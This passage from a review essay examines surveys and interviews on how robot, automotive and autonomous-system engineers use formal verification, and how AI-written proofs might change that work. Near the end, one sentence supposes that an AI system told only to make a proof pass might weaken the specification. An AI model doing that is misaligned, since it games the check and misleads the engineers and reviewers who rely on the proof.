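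The papers on data and suppliers, runtime monitors, requirements debt and data leakage quote nobody on formal methods. For most of these papers, that is little evidence that the interviewees didn't use them. Babu and colleagues, for example, publish all 15 of their questions, and every one concerns data leakage, so an engineer who proved properties of braking software every day would have had no reason to mention it.

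The papers report no mention of formal verification by the other Precog participants. This is slightly more informative, because the interviewers asked how teams ensured that a perception system was correct and how a network could become part of a safety case, and formal verification would have been a natural answer. It suggests that formal verification was not a prominent part of these teams' work in 2021 and 2022. But the papers print only selected quotations, and they cover 19 people in one country's car industry.

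The interviews also don't show why the teams did not use formal methods, because nobody asked. Lack of skills, cost, immature tools and unclear credit for using them may have played a part, or the engineers may never have considered formal methods. The broken requirement chain suggests another possible reason, since a proof needs a precise property and these teams struggled to state one for pedestrians. None of the interviewees made that connection.

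## Surveys of robot and autonomous-system developers

Unlike the car perception teams, robot developers have been asked directly about formal methods. The survey in *Robotics Software Engineering* (García, Strüber and colleagues, 2020) listed formal methods among ways to check software. Only 6% of those who gave a frequency said they used them very often or always, and a surprising number of respondents answered "don't know".

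Three other surveys cover related topics. In *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*, Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020) asked robot developers how they use simulation and what difficulties they face. In *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) had people rate advice on monitoring and testing robots that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework that lets a robot's components exchange messages. ROS was used by 88.5% of García and colleagues' respondents. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues), though published in 2025, reports a 2019 survey of people who worked on autonomous systems, many of them for space.

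| Survey | Date of the answers | People | What it asked about formal methods | Does it separate ML components? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| García and colleagues | 2020 or earlier | 156, plus 18 interviews | How often people use them | No |
| Afzal and colleagues | November 2019 | 82 | Nothing | No |
| Caldas and colleagues | November 2023 to January 2024 | 55 | Whether advice to write formal properties is useful and applicable | No |
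| Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues | April to June 2019 | 110, but only 32 to 41 on V&V and certification | Whether requirements were formal, and which tools people used | Only in the question about algorithms |

Three of the four datasets are therefore at least six years old. Testing habits probably change slowly enough for the data to remain useful, but the findings about machine learning are mostly out of date.

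### Five people out of 89

García and colleagues ran a survey about service robots, which do useful jobs for people outside factory automation, for example in hospitals or warehouses. They sent 2,499 invitations and received 156 responses, a rate of 6%. Many invitations went to people who had contributed to robot software on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also advertised the survey on Twitter and LinkedIn, so the response rate among everyone who saw it was probably lower. About 61% of the respondents worked in industry and 37% in academia.

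Respondents rated how often they used each technique, from "never" to "always". Integration testing, which checks that components work together, ranked first, with 65% choosing "very often" or "always", followed by code review (61%), unit testing (56%) and performance testing (36%). Formal methods ranked last at 6%, with 43% answering "don't know".

Those last two percentages have different bases, because the 6% leaves out everyone who answered "don't know". If all 156 people responded to the item, the numbers work out like this:

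- 43% of 156 is 67 people who answered "don't know".
- That leaves 156 − 67 = 89 people who gave a frequency.
- 6% of 89 is about five people.

Five is the only whole number that fits, since four out of 89 rounds to 4% and six rounds to 7%. These five are 3% of all 156 respondents. More than half of the survey questions were optional, so the true count could be slightly lower if some people skipped this one.

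The survey shows that regular use of formal methods was rare among robot developers, but not how many had ever tried one, because the other 84 people who gave a frequency include anyone who chose "sometimes". Gleirscher and Marmsoler's 30% for model checking, by contrast, counted anyone who had applied it even once. The two percentages for robot developers also have different bases, so the 51% left after subtracting both from 100 is not the share who don't use formal methods.

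Even in a random sample, five out of 89 would be compatible with a true share between about 2% and 13%.

### What "don't know" might mean

Some of the 67 people may not have known what formal methods are, while others may have known that but not whether their colleagues used them. The second explanation is plausible in a large organisation, and almost half of the answers about company size came from people in companies with 50 or more employees.

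However, respondents who don't know what their colleagues do should also have been unsure about code review and performance testing. García and colleagues say that they report the share of "don't know" answers in their text when it is significant, and formal methods are the only quality assurance technique for which they report one. Unfamiliarity with the term "formal methods" therefore probably explains a good part of the 43%.

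On other questions, only 4% of respondents answered "don't know" about C++ and Python, and 11% about agile development. For software product lines, a specialist approach to building families of related programs, 32% did. So did 26% for the waterfall process, even though it is standard material in software engineering courses. Robot developers often have a background in mechanical or electrical engineering, and one respondent wrote that in robotics "Software is not the goal at all," so many of them may not know software engineering terms.

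If so, the problem is more basic than the lack of education Davis's aerospace interviewees complained about. Engineers who have never heard of formal methods can't have rejected them as too expensive or immature.

People can also use a technique without recognising its name. Only 49% of respondents said they performed requirements engineering very often or always, but most interviewees collected requirements in some way. One described going through the customer's requirements and a list of features before designing the software, but said there was no official process. García and colleagues suspect that respondents took "requirements engineering" to mean dedicated tools and notation. Some users of static analysers may have read "formal methods" as narrowly.

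If everyone who answered "don't know" were a regular user, the share of regular users would be 72 out of 156, or 46%. That extreme is not credible, but the 6% figure is best reported with the 43% who answered "don't know", because the survey has no frequency of use for them.

### Real robots first, then simulators

Among the same respondents, 88% ran real-world experiments very often or always, and 79% used testing and simulation that often. For test data, 82% named simulation as a source, 75% named the monitoring of running robots, and 65% said they created data by hand from experience.

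Real-world testing is slow because so much can go wrong. One respondent described an environment "where every sensor is lying to you". An interviewee described a robot application that takes two weeks to set up, with two days spent on the task itself and eight on handling failures. Robustness was a challenge for 83% of respondents, and validation for 74%. To improve validation, respondents suggested an independent test team, a standard set of tests, and modelling as much of the system as possible so that some of the validation can run automatically. Such modelling is close to formal methods, though the respondents may not have thought of it that way.

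Afzal and colleagues report that almost 85% of their 82 respondents had used simulation for testing, including anyone who had done so even once. This figure may not hold for robot developers in general, because the researchers advertised the survey as being about simulators, and developers who work only on real hardware had little reason to take part. They recruited through robotics forums, social media and university mailing lists. Of the 151 people who took the survey, 82 finished it, and all 82 had used a simulator.

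Twenty-eight of the 82 respondents had decided against using simulation for at least one project. Fifteen of them cited a lack of time or resources, fifteen said simulation was not realistic or accurate enough, and six cited a lack of expertise (they could give several reasons). Nobody ticked "nobody suggested it", so lack of awareness does not seem to be an obstacle to simulation, though it may be one for formal methods.

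Afzal and colleagues identified ten challenges from the written answers. Three of them affect any use of simulation: the gap between simulation and reality, the effort of setting up and learning a simulator, and missing capabilities. One respondent's model had no tyres, so the simulated vehicle did not corner or brake realistically at higher speeds. Another was less concerned about the gap, writing that "not everything can be tested, but a lot can be".

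Testing is also difficult because teams have to build scenarios and environments, often by hand, and detailed simulations need expensive computers. Simulators may also give different results from the same starting conditions, which can cause false alarms. If a team runs 200 simulated tests after every code change, and each test has a 1% chance of failing only because of the simulator's randomness, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Engineers who see false alarms after most changes will soon start to ignore failures, including real ones.

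The remaining four challenges concern test automation, in which a computer runs the tests without anyone watching. Of the 69 people who answered this part, 42 had tried to automate simulated tests, and 33 of them had run into difficulties. Simulators crashed, their programming interfaces changed, and cloud servers lacked the graphics hardware the simulators needed. Some simulators could not run without a screen. One team had to connect a physical display to its server, and another respondent used a program to click the buttons.

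Some of these complaints are about particular products and may no longer apply. Afzal and colleagues noted in 2020 that newer simulators, several of them built on video game engines, already addressed some of the problems. The slowness of detailed simulation has lasted longer. An expert developing a robot to find cracks in tunnels told Caldas and colleagues that the robot's simulation ran at less than 0.3 times real speed, even on a very good computer, so one hour in the tunnel took more than three hours to simulate.

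These developers had more modest aims than the car engineers in the Precog interviews, who wanted evidence that a vehicle is safe. Most of the complaints that robot developers made to Afzal and colleagues would also apply to someone who only wanted to find bugs.

### Writing down what the robot must do

Runtime verification adds a formal specification to the monitoring that robot developers already do. An engineer writes a property in a formal language, and a tool or a programmer turns it into a monitor that checks the robot's messages against the property. Caldas and colleagues describe runtime verification as a lightweight formal method that complements model checking and theorem proving.

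Take a cleaning robot that must stop soon after its bumper hits something. In metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to ordinary logic, an engineer could write:

□ (pressed → ◇[0, 0.2] stopped)

The square means "always", and the diamond means "at some point within the next 0.2 seconds". If the bumper message arrives at 10.00 seconds and the measured wheel speed is zero at 10.18, the monitor accepts the event. If the wheels are still turning at 10.20, the monitor reports a violation and can trigger an emergency stop.

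The formula only requires the wheels to be still at some point, a flaw that is easy to miss. A robot that stops for a hundredth of a second and then drives on into the obstacle satisfies it. The engineer should have required the robot to stay still until the bumper is released. Even a correct monitor would provide no information about future runs.

To find out whether such techniques suit working roboticists, Caldas and colleagues wrote 20 guidelines based on research papers and open-source robot software, then asked people whether each was useful, clear and applicable. "Useful" referred to ROS systems in general, and "applicable" to systems the respondents had worked on. The questionnaire therefore measured what respondents thought of the guidelines more than whether they followed them.

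The survey received 55 responses, 33 to a questionnaire for developers and 22 to one for quality assurance teams. The sample leaned towards people already interested in the subject. The researchers had emailed people who wrote the papers and software from which the guidelines were drawn, so some respondents may have been rating advice based on their own work.

Most respondents agreed that the guidelines were useful, including the three on specifying what a robot should and shouldn't do. Those three recommend logic-based languages such as the one above, special-purpose languages that look more like ordinary code, and languages for describing test scenarios. Support was weaker when respondents considered whether they could apply this advice to their own projects. It was stronger for the code-like languages than for the logic-based ones, which makes sense for people who write code regularly.

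One respondent's comment suggests a reason for the difference: "I wish QA teams could do such advanced tasks." The respondent thought writing such specifications was a job for senior developers. The bumper formula shows why a company might hesitate to give the job to anyone else. A wrong specification can be worse than none, because the monitor will keep reporting that nothing is wrong.

The results did not confirm that three of the guidelines were applicable: identifying security and privacy constraints, generating tests automatically, and building models or digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a robot and its surroundings). Each was called applicable by fewer than 65% of respondents. The researchers then emailed 15 people who had disagreed, and ten replied, seven of them academics. The main objection to automatic test generation and digital twins was the effort required. One respondent,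 a researcher, wrote that a small project cannot justify the work of developing a digital twin.

Before running their questionnaire, Caldas and colleagues had wanted to include a guideline on writing contracts that state what each of a robot's components requires and guarantees. They found academic tools for this but little sign of industrial use, and dropped the guideline for lack of examples. This is the most telling evidence about use because it doesn't depend on who chose to answer a survey, although companies may use contracts in software they don't publish.

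### How developers of autonomous systems checked their work

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, who include researchers at NASA facilities, surveyed people who had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, in which engineers design software as models and often generate the code from them. Of the 129 people who started the questionnaire, 110 had this experience. Space was the most common field (40%), followed by aviation (16%), the military (13%) and the car industry (9%). When asked how serious a failure would be, 45% chose catastrophic or hazardous and 39% chose major.

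Most of the results come from far fewer than the total of 110 respondents, because people dropped out as the questionnaire went on. Ninety-nine named their industry, 38 described at least one autonomous component, and between 32 and 41 answered the later questions on V&V and certification.

| Question | People | Most common answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did you check the models? | 37 | Testing 30%, simulation 24%, manual review 20%, automated analysis 10%, not at all 6% |
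| How did you check autonomous components during development? | 34 | Simulation-based testing 20%, unit and integration testing 19%, manual review 18%, automated model analysis 3% |
| How did you monitor them in operation? | 34 | Watching variables and their ranges 29%, monitoring requirements 21%, checking that actions had the intended effect 16% |
| What happened after an error? | 34 | Notifying the operator 30%, handing over control 20%, autonomous action 16%, adapting the mission 14%, treating it as a system failure 14% |

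These percentages are probably shares of all the boxes that people ticked, although the paper presents them as shares of respondents. Respondents could choose several answers, so shares of respondents would normally add up to more than 100%, but the answers about errors add up to almost exactly 100% once the less common ones are included. It is also hard to believe that only a fifth of people working on dangerous autonomous systems tested them in simulation, when 79% of García and colleagues' respondents did testing and simulation very often or always.

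If each of the 34 people ticked five methods for checking autonomous components, there would be 170 ticks, and a method that all 34 had used would get 20% of them. The reported 20% for simulation-based testing could therefore mean that nearly everyone used it. The percentages still rank the methods, with automated model analysis clearly near the bottom, but they don't show what share of developers use each one.

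The yes-or-no questions do not have this problem. Eighteen of 32 people (56%) said they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions, seven said they had not, and seven chose "not applicable". Of the 36 people who listed the qualities they checked, 83% had checked performance and 78% correctness, but only 56% had checked safety. That is low, given that most people in the sample said a failure would be at least major, although not all the same people answered both questions.

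The questionnaire had no item called "formal methods", but they appear under other names. About eight of 33 people used tools to check their models, including the model checkers UPPAAL and PRISM. For requirements on autonomous components, natural language was more than twice as common as any kind of formal specification. Formal methods were more visible in this group than among the service robot developers, which fits the group's emphasis on space and aviation.

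Notifying a human operator was the most common response to an error. This makes sense for a drone with a pilot on the ground, but much less for a spacecraft near Mars, where a message and its reply each take minutes to arrive. It is also somewhat inconsistent with the developers' claim that between half and two thirds of the components, depending on the task, had full autonomy.

### Certification without much of a regulator

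Ten of 41 respondents (24%) told Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues that their system had gone through certification. The standards they named were NASA's, a security guide and internal company standards. None named DO-178C, although the questionnaire used its failure severity scale. Some of these ten systems may therefore have been certified by the organisation that built them rather than by a regulator such as the FAA.

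The questionnaire had no question about why the other 76% went without certification, and difficulty is only one possible reason. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suggest that standards for autonomous components did not yet exist in 2019, which may be part of the reason. Space was also the largest field in the survey, and a spacecraft doesn't need the airworthiness approval that an airliner does. Some of the systems were probably prototypes, since half of the 34 people who described their role said it included research.

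Almost half of the respondents followed no standard for modelling, and about a quarter followed none for coding. The most common coding standards came from NASA (19%) and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (18%), ahead of MISRA (13%), which began in the car industry.

Among the robot developers, 58% agreed that safety certification was a major challenge. Ten people offered García and colleagues a solution, but their solutions had little in common. One employed a specialised team, one worked with a company that knew the field, and one trained staff in standards such as ISO 13849 (safety of machinery) and IEC 61508 (safety of electronic systems in general). A small robotics company may struggle to afford any of these ways of acquiring expertise.

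A respondent also raised certification with Caldas and colleagues, objecting to fault-injection testing on the grounds that authorities would never approve safety software containing code that deliberately injects faults. None of the four surveys included a question about whether a regulator would give credit for a proof, so their results neither confirm nor contradict what Davis's interviewees said about it.

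### Very little machine learning

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues asked which algorithms each autonomous component used. Hand-written rules were the most common (35%), followed by planning systems (22%) and statistical and filtering methods (18%). Machine learning accounted for 12%, with 9% for components trained in advance and 3% for components that kept learning in operation. This low share surprised the researchers, given how much attention machine learning was getting at the time.

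Respondents described 58 components, so 12% is about seven. People could describe more than one component, and the paper reports that two of them described eight each, which is more than a quarter of the components if the total is 58. If one of those two people had worked on eight neural networks, the share would have roughly doubled. The paper's full breakdown adds up to 40 people and 70 components, not 38 and 58, so at least one of its counts is wrong.

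Only 9% of respondents came from the car industry, where neural networks for perception were already common in 2019. The figure was 33% in an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, which covered only model-based engineering. The researchers suspect that carmakers did not let their engineers talk about autonomous systems.

Seven of the 18 robotics practitioners whom García and colleagues interviewed used AI techniques, five of them to detect obstacles and other objects. In the survey, 34% of respondents called applying AI a challenge, the lowest share for any item on the list. Many respondents may never have tried to apply AI, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean that it was easy. An interviewee who worked on self-driving vehicles said it was hard to guarantee that a system trained on one dataset would be safe in a completely different environment.

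In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 in which researchers applied formal methods to robots and autonomous vehicles. Of these, 130 used model checking. Only 31 applied a formal method to a system with a component based on machine learning or similar techniques. The annual number of such papers has grown since 2018 but never exceeded six. Robot developers who wanted to prove something about a neural network would therefore have found few published examples, and a method published in a paper is still far from one that a company uses on every release.

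These surveys therefore provide almost no information on how developers verify ML components. Their questions about V&V covered whole robots, simulators in general, or autonomous components, perhaps one in eight of which had learned from data. The answers don't distinguish developers who tested a neural network in simulation from those who tested a hand-written planner.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues announced in 2025 that they were working on a second survey, partly to find out whether the use of machine learning had changed, but they do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. It would be more useful to learn whether developers check a neural network any differently from a set of rules, and the new survey could show this with hardly any extra work if more of its respondents work with machine learning. In 2019, 28 respondents each described just one autonomous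 component, so the researchers knew which algorithms it used and how its developer had checked it. The paper does not compare how components with different algorithms were checked, and the comparison would have shown little because so few of them used machine learning.

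## What engineers say after working with formal verification

Few robot developers use formal methods regularly, so surveys of them contain little about what the tools are like to work with. More detail comes from engineers at Bosch and Scania, people who prove programs correct, and companies that use the commercial tool Dezyne. Their experience is with conventional software, even when it is part of a self-driving vehicle.

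### Bosch engineers and the model checker's output

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch and then ran an experiment with 13 of them (*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, 2023). They sought people with at least basic knowledge of formal methods through internal mailing lists. About half had less than two years' experience and a quarter had more than eight. Nineteen had applied formal methods to automated driving.

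Most of the questions concerned inconsistent specifications. At Bosch, engineers can give a system a contract that states what it guarantees, then divide the system into components with their own contracts. A model checker tests whether the component contracts together imply the system's contract. Suppose an airbag system's contract guarantees a reaction to any of four crash sensors, but the contract for the component that reads the sensors guarantees a reaction to only three. The model checker would report the inconsistency and print a counterexample, a sequence of states in which the fourth sensor fires and the system does not react.

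Thirty of the 41 engineers (73%) said it was hard to some degree to identify inconsistent specifications, and 30 said it was hard to understand the cause. Opinions on formal notation were more evenly split, with 18 engineers calling it hard and 14 easy. Even among the 11 self-rated experts, five found notation hard and only three found it easy. One expert said the logics themselves were straightforward but using them to formalise real requirements was harder.

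In the experiment, the 13 engineers first looked for an inconsistency in an airbag system using the model checker's raw output. Within the next fifteen days, they did the same for a Bosch power steering system using an automatically generated explanation. The explanation listed the conflicting requirements and components in near-English sentences. It also marked the state where the error occurred, for example by showing that a steering channel was "Passive" when it should have been "Master".

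| Result, out of 13 engineers | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

There was no control group, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Kaleeswaran and colleagues also tested their own method on coworkers, who may have wanted to be kind. But the second system was harder, and the researchers had already highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which a model checker would not do. The explanations probably did help, though 13 participants are too few to tell how much.

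Although the explanations were helpful, the engineers were divided on whether they would use the tool in their own project. Four leaned towards yes, five towards no, and four had no opinion. Most of those who explained why they were reluctant to use the tool said it did not fit their current processes and tools.

### Scale, readability and readiness

Thirty-four of the 41 engineers (83%) thought formal methods were at least "probably" usable in real development. The four who answered "possibly" all named scalability as the main barrier, and a software architect with more than ten years in safety work also called formal verification very costly. But the effort can be justified even for small systems. A verification expert had found possibly critical errors in small state machines that switch automated driving functions on and off, and believed conventional tests would never have found them.

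Thirty-eight engineers could at least probably imagine using formal methods if the notation were easier to understand, though that is an easy question to say yes to. One of the three who were more hesitant thought the notation was the lesser problem, because anyone able to build a formal model could also cope with the notation.

Opinions on readiness were more mixed than the 83% suggests. One safety engineer thought formal verification would very probably make systems safer, but had seen such projects fail too many times and concluded that it was not ready for production in most cases. A verification engineer thought it probably took too much effort for the benefit.

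A systems engineer pointed out that Bosch already used formal methods inside static code analysers such as Astrée and Polyspace, and added that this works only if the tools are made as easy as possible to use. In another comment, a systems engineer said that Astrée and Polyspace find more defects than a third analyser, QA-C, but that many projects choose QA-C because people can use it without knowing anything about formal methods.

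### Eight years of attempts at Scania

In *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (2018), Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues describe six case studies over eight years at the Swedish truck maker Scania. They report that they had "so far failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale". Four of the five authors worked at Scania, and the 25 enablers and obstacles they list come from their own experience, not from a survey.

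The most successful study concerned C code that controls a truck's steering. Of 27 written requirements, 14 suited the verification method. The team proved ten of them and ran out of time for the other four. Verifying the finished module took a computer 165 seconds, after months of work done largely by master's students. When the team tried to save effort by merging a few functions into one, some verification runs did not finish within hours.

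The team never managed to prove the property it wanted for a second module, which calculated torque losses. The verification tool could not handle floating-point numbers, which are common in Scania's code, and nobody had specified precisely what the module should do.

Scania also compared two model checkers on a fuel gauge. Simulink Design Verifier works on the block diagrams that control engineers draw every day, so they found requirements fairly easy to write. But checking a single requirement on a simple component took up to four minutes. Uppaal was much faster, but the engineers first had to rebuild the component by hand as timed automata, a formalism few of them knew, and they needed extra supervision to do it.

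Slow or poorly scaling tools and low-quality written requirements caused trouble in every group of case studies. In one of them, the team could not translate 11 of 32 requirements into temporal logic, partly because some did not relate any input to an output. The team read the code to interpret ambiguous requirements. Nyberg and colleagues admit that this leaves open whether they verified what the code was intended to do or only what it already did.

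Some obstacles had little to do with the tools. Scania changes parts of its production software every week, much of the code is old, and few of its embedded-systems engineers studied computer science. ISO 26262 recommends but does not require formal verification for more critical functions, so managers need another reason to pay for new specialists. The paper calls this a Catch-22 because companies want proof that the methods work before making the investment needed to make them work.

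### Thirty people who prove programs correct

Deductive verification means proving by logic that a program meets its written specification. With an automated verifier such as Dafny, an engineer writes the program, the specification and some hints. The tool turns these into formulas and passes them to a solver, which tries to prove them without further help. With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the engineer builds more of the proof by hand and the computer checks each step.

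For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people about formal verification and analysed 29 of the interviews, leaving out one person who turned out to lack relevant experience. Fourteen of the 30 were students, mostly doctoral, 13 were senior researchers, and only three called themselves software developers or proof engineers. Seventeen had helped develop tools they used. However, 27 of the 30 interviews covered at least one project carried out at a company or with an industrial partner. Most projects involved algorithms, cryptography, security or systems code, so the results may not apply to cars and aircraft.

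The interviewers asked each person to describe a success and a failure, then asked what was hardest and what kept others from adopting verification. Each count below includes only the people who raised that point.

| Point raised | People, out of 29 |
| --- | --- |
| How critical the software is decides whether verification is worthwhile | 22 |
| Verification requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Performance of automated verifiers is a concern | 16 |
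| Communicating with non-experts is difficult | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Constructing the proof is among the hardest parts | 12 |
| Maintaining proofs is a problem | 12 |
| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Automated verifiers are black boxes | 9 |

Nine people said that verifying software takes a different way of thinking from writing it. As in Davis's aerospace interviews, experts were often describing what other people lack. But this group also described its own difficulties, and 12 of these experienced people still found constructing the proof one of the hardest parts. Presumably, training would help beginners reach this level of expertise, but many would still find proofs hard.

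**Control over automation.** Ten people wanted more automation or said that its absence was a problem, but users of automated verifiers also complained that they couldn't control the tools. When the solver fails to find a proof, the program may be wrong, a hint may be missing, or the solver may have received too much information at once. One interviewee said that an overloaded solver can no longer prove that one plus one equals two. Users usually fix this by hiding facts the solver doesn't need and splitting the proof into smaller pieces, so they do by hand some of the work the tool was supposed to automate. Brugger and colleagues therefore recommend tools that work automatically on easy problems but let experts see and direct what the solver is doing.

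A proof applies to one version of a program, so engineers may have to repair the specification, the hints and the proof after a change. Eight people complained that small edits could break proofs, sometimes in seemingly unrelated places. Several interviewees therefore preferred to verify code that rarely changes. Others recommended starting early, because code written with verification in mind is easier to prove. The two approaches conflict, since code changes most at the start of a project, and a company like Scania would struggle to follow either.

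**Usability.** Eight people found it hard to identify what had caused an error, and ten valued counterexamples when a proof failed. The Bosch experiment suggests that a counterexample helps only if the engineer can read it. One person became annoyed if a proof took more than ten seconds, and another said that waiting more than 30 seconds for meaningful feedback was unbearable.

Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*. Those who came from ordinary software engineering particularly liked that the verifier shows what a change affects, so they could optimise code aggressively without fear of breaking it. However, a harmless change can also break a proof, so engineers have to find out whether a broken proof indicates a real problem.

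### Companies that use Dezyne

*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favorable account, based on interviews with seven practitioners at companies that use Dezyne. The tool is made by the Dutch firm Verum, whose customers include Philips, ASML and Thermo Fisher Scientific.

Engineers who use Dezyne avoid some of the work that Scania's engineers found hard. They write components in a language that resembles ordinary code, and the tool translates it for a model checker, which looks for standard faults such as deadlocks, where components wait for each other forever. Engineers can add their own conditions by marking some situations as illegal. In the paper's cruise control example, throttle control must not be active while the driver is pressing a pedal. Dezyne proves within seconds that the controller can never reach that state, then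 generates C or C++ code from the verified model. Engineers don't have to write a proof or keep a separate model consistent with the code. The proof assumes that components written outside Dezyne, such as the pedal sensor's software, behave as their interfaces describe.

The practitioners reported only minor changes to development and operation, and said they spent less effort finding defects. Most of the changes came in the design stage, so the approach mainly moved work earlier. Four of the seven said it scaled considerably. When a component was too large to verify, they split it, and one developer had always been able to reduce verification time to minutes this way.

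Splitting has drawbacks, which may be why the same people gave scalability high priority when asked what researchers should improve. They also said that Dezyne was hard to learn and that complex algorithms were hard to express in it. Dezyne is better suited to software that coordinates events, such as a controller responding to buttons and sensors, than to software that performs long calculations.

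Verum's management chose who the researchers could interview, which Chiari and colleagues acknowledge may have excluded less enthusiastic users. One of the five authors also works for Verum. Interviewees needed at least six months' experience with formal methods and Dezyne, which leaves out anyone who gave up in the first few weeks. The study is good evidence that formal verification can fit into an industrial process, but it doesn't reliably show how often it does.

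It also doesn't contradict the deductive verification interviews. Proving that two components never deadlock takes less work from the engineer than proving that a program computes the right answer, so companies can reasonably find the first manageable and the second too expensive.

### Tools for neural networks

None of these people were describing tools that verify neural networks. A search of one preprint archive found no study of engineers' views on using such tools, but the search was narrow enough that such a study may exist.

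The closest match is *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025), which reports interviews with four academic researchers about debugging networks. The four came from 228 responses to a sign-up survey, many of which were invalid. They relied on dashboards that track training, print statements and their own scripts, and wanted tools that would suggest fixes as well as detect problems. They did not mention formal verifiers, but they were not asked about them, so little can be concluded from the omission.

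The people who build neural network verifiers have published their own list of shortcomings. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of the verifiers Marabou and PyRAT, examined what happens before and after the proof itself. They found problems in several places:

- **Writing the property.** The standard query language, VNN-LIB, can refer to only one network at a time and has no formally defined meaning. A robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.
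- **Translating real quantities into numbers.** A yes-or-no input may become 0 or 1. To save computing time, engineers often let the verifier consider everything in between, so it may report a failure at 0.97, a value that means nothing in the real system.
- **Connecting the proof to the running network.** Many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, but computers round. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly above 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Other researchers have found inputs that violate a proved property once rounding is taken into account.
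- **Connecting the network to the rest of the system.** A car maker wants to prove something about the braking system, and a proof about the network is only one step towards that. Support for joining the two was still at an early stage.

The authors compared existing tools on five features that would address such problems. No tool had all five, and some of the leading verifiers had none. The authors argue that better programming languages are the solution, so they had a reason to emphasise gaps that languages could fill. But they had little to gain from making their own tools look immature, and Scania had the same kind of trouble with floating-point numbers in conventional code.

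For engineers, "immature tools" covers both awkward interfaces and the possibility that a company runs a verifier successfully without proving anything about the network in its product.

### Writing the proof and deciding what to prove

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs, which affects some of these complaints more than others. A short Dafny program in Mugnier and colleagues' paper helps to distinguish them. The program takes a price and a discount percentage, and its contract states that the result will not be negative. Dafny cannot prove this without a one-line hint about the sign of the product, because its solver has trouble with the multiplication.

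Finding that hint is proof work, and an AI system can try many hints until one works. The engineer doesn't have to trust the AI system or follow its reasoning, because the verifier rejects a hint that doesn't hold.

The contract as written would allow a result of a million for a price of 100. One of the interviewed engineers pointed out that it should also require the result not to exceed the price. Even with that condition, the program could return the wrong number. For a price of 100 and a discount of 20%, it returns 20, the amount of the discount. If the rest of the system expects the price after the discount, the result should be 80. Both numbers satisfy the improved contract, so proving that the program meets it doesn't establish which one the shop wanted.

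The objection about skills therefore becomes only partly weaker. Many of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed found it difficult to guide a solver or construct an argument by induction, and engineers will have less need for these skills. But engineers will still need to read a formal specification and notice what it leaves out, and one interviewee found specifications harder to understand than code.

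How much time AI saves depends on how a project divides its work between proofs and specifications. Suppose a team spends 60 days on proofs and 40 on specifications, and AI systems take over nine tenths of the proof work. The total falls from 100 days to 46, and it could not fall below 40 even if the proofs took no time. If the team had instead spent 20 days on proofs and 80 on specifications, it would save only 18 days.

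None of these studies measured that division, but there are hints that specification is often a large part of the work. A verification expert at Bosch recalled a project in which formalising the system and its requirements took a couple of hours and model checking took a few seconds. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees called getting the user's intent out of somebody's head and into writing "the bottleneck". A Dezyne user, who writes no proofs, said the main problem was knowing whether the model was the right one. The months of work at Scania included a lot of annotation that an AI system might now do, but also arguments about what ambiguous requirements meant.

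AI systems can also draft specifications, and eight of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees looked forward to help with specifications or proofs. A draft could save a lot of typing and might expose contradictions early, but somebody still has to confirm that it matches what the company wants. Mugnier and colleagues found that tests and code reviews are among the few ways developers can catch a wrong specification, because the verifier will not flag it. Some developers generalise existing tests into properties to prove. Others first write requirements in plain language, then use a tool that places each one beside the matching code so a reviewer can compare the two.

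Maintaining proofs should also take less work, for similar reasons. If an engineer makes a sorting routine faster without changing what it does, an AI system can repair the proof overnight and the specification stays the same. But if the engineer changes how hard a car brakes in rain, the old specification may be wrong, and a successful proof repair could hide the error. An AI system told only to make the proof pass might also weaken the specification. Reviewers would need to check every specification change closely, and the Dafny users already found that verification made reviews more work.

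The 2026 evidence from practitioners comes from outside safety-critical industry. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) reports surveys of developers and auditors who work on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Interactive language models were the most popular tools in both groups. Even so, the main barriers to adopting security tools were the effort of integrating them, the limited range of programming languages they support, and the effort of writing specifications. This fits the idea that specification remains laborious even when AI help is widely available. But respondents may mostly use language models to look for bugs, so the surveys don't show how much AI has reduced the effort of producing a proof.

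Other objections hardly depend on who writes the proof. A regulator that accepts a formal proof under DO-333 will still want the team to justify the proof's assumptions and show that the requirements are complete. Engineers who don't want a new tool in their process may also not want one that comes with an AI system.

The savings in proof labour are likely to be smaller still for neural networks, because verifiers such as Marabou already search for proofs automatically and leave little human proof-writing to replace. AI systems could help build faster verifiers or translate queries between tools, which would address some of the gaps that Cordeiro and colleagues list. They could also propose properties for a pedestrian detector, but the perception engineers interviewed in Sweden could not say how much variety their data needed or what counted as good enough, and making proofs easier to produce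 would not answer either question.

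## Interviews on certifying machine learning in aviation, 2025 and 2026

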